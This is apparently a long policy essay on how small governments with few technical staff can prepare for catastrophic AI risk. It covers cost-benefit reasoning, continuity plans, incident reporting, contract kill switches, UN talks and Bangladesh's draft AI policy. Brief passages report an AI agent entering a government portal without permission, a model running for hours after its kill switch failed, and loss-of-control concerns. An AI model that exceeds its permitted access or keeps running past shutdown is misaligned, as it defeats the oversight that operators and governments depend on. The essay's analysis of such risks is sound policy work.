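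The disaster plan also suggests which dangers get attention. Officials set up a technical commission on drought in 2022, in the middle of a roughly three-year drought. They share volcano monitoring with Chile, whose volcanoes have repeatedly dropped ash on Argentina. By contrast, República Argentina acknowledges that the country has never taken earthquakes as seriously as it should, because they have rarely struck its most populated areas. An earthquake killed 10,000 people in San Juan in 1944. If a danger with that record gets too little attention, it will be hard to get officials to attend to one with no recent victims.

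Ulloa Ruiz, Torres Celis and colleagues continued the research on the food plan in *Soluciones alimentarias resilientes para evitar la hambruna masiva durante un invierno nuclear* (2024), which modelled Argentina's food supply in the 150-million-ton case. Without changes, production would fall to 1,500 calories per person per day, causing famine. With changes, it could reach 7,800 to 14,000, three to six times what the population needs, leaving plenty to export.

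These figures are estimates by people who want the plan adopted, and two of the article's authors were among the experts interviewed for the 2023 proposal. The changes would also have to work during a global crisis. Argentina made less than half of the fertiliser it used in 2020, so farmers would need imports just as trade was breaking down.

The most useful lesson for AI is that a government can plan for the effects of a disaster without being able to prevent it or knowing what will cause it. Rationing works the same way after a war or an eruption, and paper records help a hospital after either an AI-assisted attack or an ordinary power cut. The case also shows that an existing planning cycle is useful, since La Ruffa had a document to which she could try to add the new danger.

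The modelling is harder to copy for AI risk because researchers can estimate how much wheat will grow at a given temperature, but nobody has a similar way to calculate how much damage an AI system will do. Argentina is also a major food exporter with plenty of farmland. A small island that imports most of its food could not produce a surplus, and it has even less control over the software it imports.

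### When the decision depends on a guess

The value of preparing for a disaster can be written as

V = p × L × f,

where p is the probability of the disaster in a given year, L is the loss it would cause and f is the share of that loss that preparation would prevent.

In a hypothetical country, an AI-assisted attack on banks, ports and electricity would cost $2.5 billion. Employing one officer for a year to arrange backups and drills would cost $20,000 and, if the attack came, would prevent 1 percent of the loss, or $25 million.

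If the annual probability of the attack is 1 in 10,000, the officer's work is worth $2,500 and the ministry should not pay for it. At 1 in 1,000, the work is worth $25,000, slightly more than it costs. At 1 in 100, it is worth $250,000, far more than it costs. The loss and the officer's work are the same in all three cases, so the decision depends entirely on the probability, which is the number experts know least about.

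The post breaks even at a probability of 1 in 1,250. The minister therefore needs to know only whether the true probability is higher or lower than that, but reasonable experts could disagree even about this. If the minister averages the three estimates with equal weight, the work is worth $92,500, but 90 percent of that comes from the highest estimate, so one pessimistic expert would in effect have made the decision.

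In a ministry with four digital-policy officers, assigning one to prepare for an attack means losing that officer's other work as well as paying a salary. If the officer would otherwise finish a data protection rule worth $100,000 to the public, preparation is the better use of the year only when the probability of an attack is above 1 in 250.

More evidence would improve some of these numbers. A drill can show how quickly a bank restores its records, which helps estimate f. The probability of a disaster is much harder to estimate, because even 50 years without one would be compatible with an annual risk of about 6 percent, and frontier AI has existed for far less time.

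The Argentine proposal has the same weakness. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales cites annual probabilities of about 0.0001 percent for a giant asteroid impact, 0.01 percent for a supervolcanic eruption and 1 percent for nuclear war. Nuclear war therefore accounts for about 99 percent of the combined probability. Scientists can check the other two estimates against craters and old layers of ash, but they have no such record for nuclear war. Most possible nuclear wars would also produce less soot than the extreme case. In the mildest war modelled, which produces 5 million tons of soot, world calorie production would fall by about 7 percent.

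The calculation can also mislead when L is the death of everyone on Earth, because almost any probability then seems to justify almost any expense. An adviser could use it to demand an officer for AI, one for asteroids and one for pandemics. The error is to leave f, the share of the damage the officer would prevent, unchanged as L grows. One officer in a small ministry might prevent 1 percent of the damage from a national payment failure, but would prevent almost none of the damage if humanity lost control of AI. The calculation is most useful for disasters whose outcome the officer could noticeably affect.

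A government might still reasonably pay more than the expected value. Losing a third of a year's national income at once is worse than losing the same amount in small pieces over a century, which is why people buy insurance. This strengthens the case for preparation but does not give the minister an estimate of the probability.

### Acting before there is proof

Governments deciding whether to wait for better evidence about AI risks face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but "waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable".

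The dilemma is harder for some dangers than for others. Bengio and colleagues found robust evidence on harm from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity weaknesses, but for dangers that depend on future abilities, researchers still rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Such evidence can also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues reviewed work published before December 2025 and judged that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. The break-in at Hugging Face the following July does not refute that judgement, because it was not a permanent loss of control, but a ministry that had planned around the review would have had good reason to reconsider its plans within months.

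Whether waiting makes sense depends partly on how long preparation takes. Suppose a ministry needs 18 months to recruit and train someone who can handle an AI-assisted attack, and the first clear warning comes six months before the harm. If the ministry waits for the warning, its officer will be ready a year after the harm. The ministry could safely wait if it only needed to print a list of emergency phone numbers.

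Governments have more opportunity to prepare or correct mistakes with haze and sea level rise than with AI. Forecasters can often warn of a dry season months before the haze arrives. Sea level rises slowly enough for engineers to revise a sea wall, even if the warming lasts for centuries. But a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall them if someone later finds a dangerous use.

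Acting early can also do harm. A law written for current chatbots may not fit later AI agents, and an adviser who predicts a disaster that doesn't come may lose the minister's trust. A ministry could also delay useful tools. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) describes AI systems that help health workers read scans where there are no specialists. If officials blocked such a system because of a vague fear about AI, they would harm patients.

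How much harm each of the two mistakes does therefore depends on the measure. A backup that nobody needs wastes a little money. A ban on diagnostic software could lead to deaths, and so could having no backup during an attack. The case for acting before there is proof is strongest when a measure takes a long time to prepare, costs little and is easy to reverse.

### The case for leaving AI risk to others

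Many people would accept all of this and still argue that small states should leave AI risk to richer countries, because small states have almost no influence over frontier AI and have more urgent problems.

Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, argues that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its AI companies when it could regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that would expose confidential models and training methods. Developing countries depend on both countries for technology, and many care more about getting access to it than about regulating it. Even Britain, a rich country, gave its AI safety institute only £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week.

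The claim is right if influence means changing what a frontier developer builds next year. An officer in Vientiane could work on that full time and make no difference.

Small states can use their votes to change international texts and sometimes legal duties, which takes little effort once a government has a position. The island states used theirs to get a question about climate change before the International Court of Justice, and a similar group could press for a common standard on AI testing. But such votes have not brought emissions down or stopped anyone from building autonomous weapons.

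Small states' votes might matter more after a disaster. Chatham House expects that lasting rules for AI may emerge only in a crisis, when governments would lose more by doing nothing than by cooperating. Small states that had already agreed on a proposal could then get parts of it into the new rules. But the major powers might also negotiate in a hurry and in private, so the possibility of influence after a crisis justifies some diplomatic work in advance, but not a large programme.

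The reply that small states can bargain jointly is weaker, because a threat to refuse a technology that their hospitals and businesses want is not very credible. A few poor countries do have minerals the industry needs (the Democratic Republic of Congo dominates the world's cobalt supply), and in theory they could offer these in return for safety commitments. But Rethink Priorities warns that demand for such minerals tends to enrich the elites of badly governed states, and those elites would have little reason to give up income for model testing.

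The argument from urgent needs is harder to answer. Rethink Priorities reports that neglected tropical diseases account for roughly 12 percent of the global burden of disease but receive less than 1 percent of research spending. It also cites earlier research in which weather forecasts sent by text message raised crop yields in sub-Saharan Africa by up to 66 percent. An officer who helped set up even a much less successful service could do a lot of good within a year, while one who prepares for an AI catastrophe may never see any benefit from the work.

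Advocates often respond that AI itself threatens poorer countries' development. Rethink Priorities agrees in part, and wants funders to put these countries' regulatory capacity on the development agenda, but warns that technology cannot replace political will. These are good reasons for a small government to have someone who understands AI, but they don't justify having that person work on catastrophe.

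Urgent needs therefore justify rejecting any work on catastrophic risk whose supporters cannot show what it would achieve, but they do not justify rejecting all work on catastrophic risk. In the invented country, a minister who chose the data protection rule over the year of preparation would be assuming that the annual probability of an attack was below 1 in 250.

The best reply is that a state can reasonably leave prevention to others, but nobody else has the job of preparing for its own exposure. ORCG, the organisation behind the Argentine food proposal, argues in its *Teoría de Cambio del Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* that no country can protect all of humanity alone, so each must be ready to protect its own citizens. Richer countries may persuade a developer to delay a dangerous model, which would benefit everyone, but they are much less likely to keep copies of another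 country's hospital records or decide who may shut down its payment system.

National safeguards could limit only some of the harm if international rules fail, so advocates who call them the last line of defence overstate their value. Bengio and colleagues support part of the advocates' case, since they expect that measures to manage AI risk will fail to prevent some incidents and see a role for stronger infrastructure and for institutions that can respond to new threats. A prepared government could shorten a blackout or notice an outbreak sooner, but it could not regain control of a system running in another country. If the government itself uses AI against its citizens, they will need courts and journalists more than a prepared ministry.

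## What a government with few technical staff can be asked to do

A minister who agrees that the country should prepare for its own exposure to AI risk still needs something specific to approve. According to Kingdon, a problem without a workable proposal tends to drop off the agenda because officials turn to problems they can do something about. Where technical staff are scarce, a proposal is workable only if existing staff have time to carry it out.

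### Eighty spare days

Suppose the communications ministry's four digital-policy officers each work 220 days a year, or 880 days between them. Existing duties, such as the data protection rule, ministers' questions and regional meetings, take up 800 of those days, which leaves 80 for anything new.

If a licensing scheme for AI systems would take 120 days of work, the proposal will fail, however good the scheme is, unless the minister agrees to drop at least 40 days of existing work. A request that takes 15 days can pass without dropping any.

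The 80 days are also scattered through the year, at 20 per officer, so they suit tasks that an officer can put down and pick up again. Recurring tasks are especially demanding because they use up days every year. If the ministry agreed to five tasks that each took 15 days a year, it would have only five days a year left for other work.

The table gives rough, invented costs for six requests. It counts only the ministry's own time.

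| Request | Ministry's days, first year | Who else must cooperate | Effect on catastrophic risk | Useful if no catastrophe occurs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named contact point | 8 | Developers, neighbouring states | Small alone, but helps the other measures work | Yes |
| AI incidents added to an existing response team's work | 15 | The team, banks, hospitals | Earlier warning of misuse | Yes |
| Reliance on foreign evaluations | 20 | Foreign testers, developers | May keep an unsafe system out of essential services | Yes, for any AI the government buys |
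| Purchase conditions | 12 | Suppliers, government lawyers | Limits harm from systems the government has bought | Yes |
| Prepared position for UN talks | 15 | Other governments | Small chance of affecting how developers test and control frontier AI | Partly |
| Continuity plans for banks, power and health | 30 | Central bank, utilities, hospitals | Less damage from attacks and failures | Yes |

All six would take 100 days, so the ministry has to choose. The contact point, incident reporting, purchase conditions and continuity plans together take 65 days. The minister could use the other 15 for the UN position or keep them for emergencies. Reliance on foreign evaluations could wait a year, unless the government is about to buy an important AI system.

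### A contact point and a reporting line

To set up a contact point, the minister signs a letter naming one officer and a deputy. The ministry gives them a phone number and a shared mailbox that stay the same when staff change. The officers send these details to the main AI developers, neighbouring governments and the UN, and list the people to call within the country, such as the central bank's head of security and the power company's night manager.

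OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, based on a March 2026 workshop with officials from 12 African countries, similarly recommends that governments name focal points for regional work on AI. A contact would also be useful when a developer's own system causes trouble. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health insurance statistics without permission, and the prime minister disclosed it in September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). If this happened in a small state without a named contact, the developer might not know whom to call.

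A developer might also decide not to call anyone. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wants the law to require companies to write incident reports and inform victims, according to ITPro's *Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules*. Until such laws exist, a contact point depends largely on developers' willingness to report incidents.

An incident response team can start covering AI incidents mostly by changing its incident form. The team already asks who was attacked and when. It would also ask whether an AI system was involved, which one, and whether staff were able to stop it. An officer would agree with banks and hospitals on which incidents they should report within a day, spend an afternoon training the team, and count the reports every three months.

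Victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, so the form needs a box for "unknown" and a question about signs such as unusual speed. The ministry should borrow its definitions from a larger country to save time and make its figures comparable with other countries'. In Bridgetown, Guterres also asked for common terminology, WAM reported. If neighbouring countries set up a joint warning desk, it could use the same reports. In a country with no response team, the central bank could keep the record for financial services, but starting a new team would take far more than 15 days.

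### Relying on other people's tests

Regulatory reliance means basing a decision on another authority's assessment instead of repeating the work. Medicines regulators do this routinely. Under World Health Organization guidance, a regulator may give significant weight to a trusted foreign authority's review of a drug, but it remains responsible for its own decision. The Caribbean Regulatory System, a regional body, reviews medicines that trusted authorities have already approved and recommends them to CARICOM governments. Its reviewers don't have to repeat the clinical trials, but they do need to know that the product on offer is the one the foreign authority assessed.

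A ministry could follow the same steps before a hospital or power company buys an AI system:

1. Choose two or three evaluators it trusts, preferably in different countries.
2. Check that they tested the same version of the model that the supplier is selling.
3. List what differs locally, such as the language, the users and the equipment the system will control.
4. Accept the system, accept it with conditions or refuse it, and write down the reasons and a date for another look.

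The comparison with medicines has weaknesses. A drug's ingredients stay the same after approval, but the model behind an AI system may change. A drug regulator decides whether a product may go on sale, while an evaluation of a frontier model usually describes what the model can do, and the buyer has to judge whether that is safe enough.

AI evaluators also have much less power over companies. The UN's scientific panel found that companies largely design the methods used to evaluate them, and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, according to Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*. Evaluators can also lose access for political reasons. ITPro reported that President Trump asked American developers to stop sharing unreleased systems with Britain's AI institute, and that Anthropic then kept the institute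 from examining Claude Mythos 5.1. Trump has reportedly reversed the request, but for a while any government relying on the British tests would have had none for that model. If many governments rely on the same institute, they will all miss any dangerous ability it fails to detect.

Foreign tests may also fit local conditions badly. Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* gives the example of a common bias test that covers race, religion and disability but not caste. To adapt it for India, evaluators had to check the questions by hand, add new ones, have people judge whether they made sense locally, translate them into seven languages and develop new ways of scoring the answers. Such work can take several months, and paid access to a closed model can cost thousands of dollars. A ministry with 20 days could not do it, but it could run a small local-language test like the one the hospital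 ran on its chatbot.

Officials can get some help without relying on one country. The United Nations says its panel's annual reports and thematic briefs are meant to be accessible to every member state. An officer can use them to decide which dangers to ask a supplier about, but not to determine whether a particular product is safe.

### Conditions of sale

Answering questions in Bridgetown, Mottley agreed that a frontier developer should have to pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados, allAfrica reported. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the developer's models in an emergency. She said that being able to stop using what she had bought had to be "a condition of the sale".

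A ministry can act on part of this without a new law by writing a page of standard terms for government contracts:

- Staff may disconnect the system at any time without penalty.
- The supplier must warn the buyer before changing the underlying model and report serious incidents within a day.
- The supplier pays for damage the system causes, up to an agreed amount.
- The buyer tests the shut-off before making the final payment, and again every year.

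Officials at the OECD's Nairobi workshop had few other ways to influence systems developed and run abroad. The OECD lists taxes on local revenue and conditions for market access, and describes both as partial. A large supplier may refuse to change its contract for a small customer. The government can still practise disconnecting a cloud service, which mostly requires knowing who holds the passwords. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that systems on local machines are harder to switch off remotely, because somebody needs a way to send the command and a user may have disabled it.

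The annual test matters because a switch can fail. According to Fladgate, an automated kill switch failed on 20 September 2026, and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has asked whether the law should require developers to have a switch that a third party can verify, as Rai reported in *AI firms may need mandatory 'kill switches', says Anthropic co-founder*. A small government could not verify a developer's switch itself, but it can check that its own hospital's system stops when a nurse presses the button.

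Mottley's two demands cover different situations. A right to disconnect protects a government from a system it bought. It would not help a Barbadian bank under attack from an agent running on somebody else's computers, because the government would have nothing to switch off. Liability could cover that attack, but the bank may have no contract with the developer, so Barbados would need a law that makes the developer pay and a way to enforce a judgment against a company with no property on the island. That is a much larger request than a page of contract terms, and probably one for a group of states to pursue.

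Other governments and companies can also switch off AI systems. The US government used an export-control order to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate American users from others, so it disabled the models for everyone, and British users lost access without warning, according to Mondaq. A hospital that cannot work without an AI system is therefore in danger whoever turns it off, and a right to disconnect is of little use to it in an emergency.

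### A position for UN talks

An officer preparing for the UN's meeting in New York in May 2027 needs about a page setting out what the government wants, what it can accept, and what the delegate must refer to the capital. The officer can start from a neighbour's text or a CARICOM draft, get the foreign ministry's approval and send the result to the country's UN mission. The 15 days include the trip to New York.

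Preparation matters more for small delegations because sessions can overlap. The United Nations planned to run up to two thematic discussions at a time at its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, so a delegate who goes alone could miss up to half of them and should decide beforehand which to attend.

Guterres says he wants compatible national approaches rather than a single one, according to Berliner Zeitung. A small state can use the talks to make requests that would ease its own work. It could ask evaluators to publish which version of a model they tested and what they left out. It could also ask developers to agree to notify its contact point when one of their agents has entered a system in the country. Neither request requires a poor country to build a testing laboratory.

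The position could also support independent tests before developers release a dangerous model. This is the only one of the six requests aimed at preventing a loss of control where it would begin. One small state's vote is unlikely to change the outcome, so the ministry should not spend 60 days on it.

### Keeping banks, power and hospitals running

Continuity plans cost the most, but they would probably reduce the damage from an AI-assisted attack more than anything else on the list. An officer asks each essential service how long it can run without the internet or its main supplier, when staff last restored a backup, and who may order a shutdown. Each service then writes a short plan and practises it once a year. At least one drill should combine failures, because a plan for a power cut may depend on buying fuel by card when card payments are also down.

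Most of the work falls outside the ministry. If ten organisations each spend 15 days on their plans, they will need another 150 days in total, almost twice the ministry's spare time. Hospitals may be as short of staff as the ministry. The central bank or energy regulator should therefore lead where it already has the authority to require such plans, and the ministry should look for gaps between the plans.

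Governments have reasons to do this work apart from AI risk. Indonesia's national data centre suffered a major breach in 2024 (Chowdhury and Das, 2026, *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*). Backups and drills would help after another breach like that, whether or not AI caused it.

### Institutions in form only

The opposite error is to ask for institutions the government cannot run. Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why development reforms fail, describe governments that copy the outward form of successful institutions without performing their function. They call this "isomorphic mimicry", by analogy with harmless animals that have evolved to look like dangerous ones.

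Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock argue that governments have good reason to pass laws and open agencies even if the agencies don't work, because doing so keeps donors' support. A donor can see within a year that a law has passed or an agency has opened, but it may take ten years to find out whether the agency works. Officials may then give the new agency more work than its staff can do, and it fails before its staff have had time to learn. The three recommend starting from a specific local problem, trying small solutions and changing them as the results come in.

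This kind of copying is easy in AI policy because detailed foreign templates already exist. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe how European rules spread to other countries, and cite critics who doubt that the rules suit local conditions or that poorer governments can enforce them. Even the EU, whose AI Office has around 140 staff, has struggled to set up enforcement. Member states had until August 2025 to name their national enforcement bodies, but only eight of 27 had formally done so when Chowdhury and Das wrote.

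Chowdhury and Das give several examples of promised offices that do not exist. Ghana launched a strategy in 2023, but its cabinet approved it only in February 2026, and the planned Responsible AI Office has not opened. Indonesia's 2020 strategy called for an AI Ethics Council, which is still missing. Rwanda's Responsible AI Office had not opened by April 2026 either. Rwanda's policy needed $76.5 million over five years, and the government had raised $1.2 million by 2023. It approved the policy that same year, so the figure is weak evidence of what it has raised since.

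Most governments can still avoid this mistake. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026).

### Bangladesh's draft policy

Bangladesh's interim government published a draft AI policy for 2026–2030 on 28 January 2026 and invited comments. The draft would require impact assessments for high-risk AI systems, ban social scoring and mass surveillance, and set up an innovation fund, according to Jago News' *জাতীয় এআই নীতিমালার খসড়া প্রকাশ*. Chowdhury and Das, two former Bangladeshi civil servants, count seven proposed regulatory bodies in the draft. They say it also proposes a national language model and an oversight committee with some of the powers of a court.

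Bangladesh's government would probably struggle to staff seven new bodies. New regulators there usually start with officials on loan from other ministries. A planned data authority would probably begin with about a dozen, most of whom know nothing about machine learning. Seven bodies of that size would need about 84 officials. Bangladesh could find that many, but finding enough who can judge an impact assessment would be much harder. Major government databases cannot yet exchange information, so a regulator might struggle even to find out which AI systems ministries use.

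The case is weaker evidence of failure than it first appears, because nobody has tried to run the seven bodies. The document was a draft, although Chowdhury and Das call it a new national policy. Digi Bangla Tech's *National AI Policy to Be Finalized Ahead of Election* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the senior official responsible promised to finish it before the national election. By July 2026 a new government was still working on an AI policy, according to The Financial Express' *Bangladesh drafting human centric AI policy* (2026). That government may keep, merge or drop the seven bodies.

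Bangladesh's earlier draft AI policy, from 2024, lapsed after the government fell that year, as Hasan reported in *Draft AI policy targets innovation, better public services*. The Daily Star reported that proposals at that stage included a national centre of excellence and a high-level advisory council. Officials have therefore spent at least two years designing institutions on paper. They could have used that time to train a few people or back up a database.

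### What an ambitious law can still do

Others see the Bangladeshi draft as a good start. *Bangladesh's AI Moment* (Wasif, 2026) calls it a genuine attempt to build governance before AI use outpaces oversight. Rules may be easier to pass before companies and ministries depend on the systems those rules would restrict. A law can also give future officials grounds to ask for funding and show foreign suppliers what the government intends to enforce.

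The lead paint case in Malawi supports this defence, because the standards bureau could act on the test results under a rule it already had. An unenforced AI rule might become useful in the same way after an incident. But the bureau already had staff and an established role, which seven new AI bodies would not have.

Parts of an ambitious law can also work with very few staff. If the law bans social scoring, a newspaper or a citizen with a lawyer can challenge a ministry that does it. Mandatory impact assessments, however, need staff to read them from the first day. A government could pass the ban now and bring the assessment requirement into force only when it has hired those staff.

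Chowdhury and Das object that an unenforceable law can mislead citizens into thinking they are protected and investors into thinking there is a working regulator. They would begin with connected government databases, one well-funded regulator, training for civil servants and a focus on two or three sectors. This plan is sensible for Bangladesh but far too much for a ministry with 80 spare days. The OECD suggests a less demanding approach, which is to look for useful provisions in existing data protection, consumer and sector laws before drafting new ones.

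Free help with drafting carries the same risk as other outside advice. Chowdhury and Das cite a report that Google committed $2.1 million to developing Nigeria's AI strategy. They also say that a Google report guided the strategy and recommended cloud services, which Google sells. The strategy still rated high on safety, so company money does not always lead to weak rules.

### Surveillance and lapsed plans

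Even a modest safety measure can give a government new ways to watch people. An incident response team that asks banks and telephone companies for reports will learn a lot about their customers. If the team sits inside the security services, ministers could use it to find critics as well as attackers.

Bangladesh shows why this worry is realistic. According to The Financial Express' *Draft AI policy tightens state oversight*, the January draft would ban mass surveillance but greatly expand state oversight of data and algorithms. A separate ordinance, which is not an AI law, created a body with broad surveillance powers under a council chaired by the home secretary. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh* criticised the council's lack of independence, though the statement had to rely on limited press reports.

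An adviser can reduce the danger by writing limits into the request. Incident reports should describe systems and faults and leave out customers' names and messages. The team should publish the number of reports it receives and pass information to the police only when the law already requires it. In a country where courts and journalists cannot enforce such limits, it may be safer to leave incident reporting out of the request and begin with backups, which give the government no new information about anyone.

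Modest plans can also lapse when an official leaves. The contact point is the most fragile of the six measures because it depends on two people. Purchase conditions last longer because a signed contract still binds the supplier after the officer who wrote it leaves. A continuity drill is more likely to survive if the central bank includes it in its yearly inspection than if an enthusiastic officer arranges it.

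The ministry can name a deputy for each task and allow two days for a handover. It could also ask the national auditor to call the emergency number once a year, at night, and report to parliament whether anybody answered.
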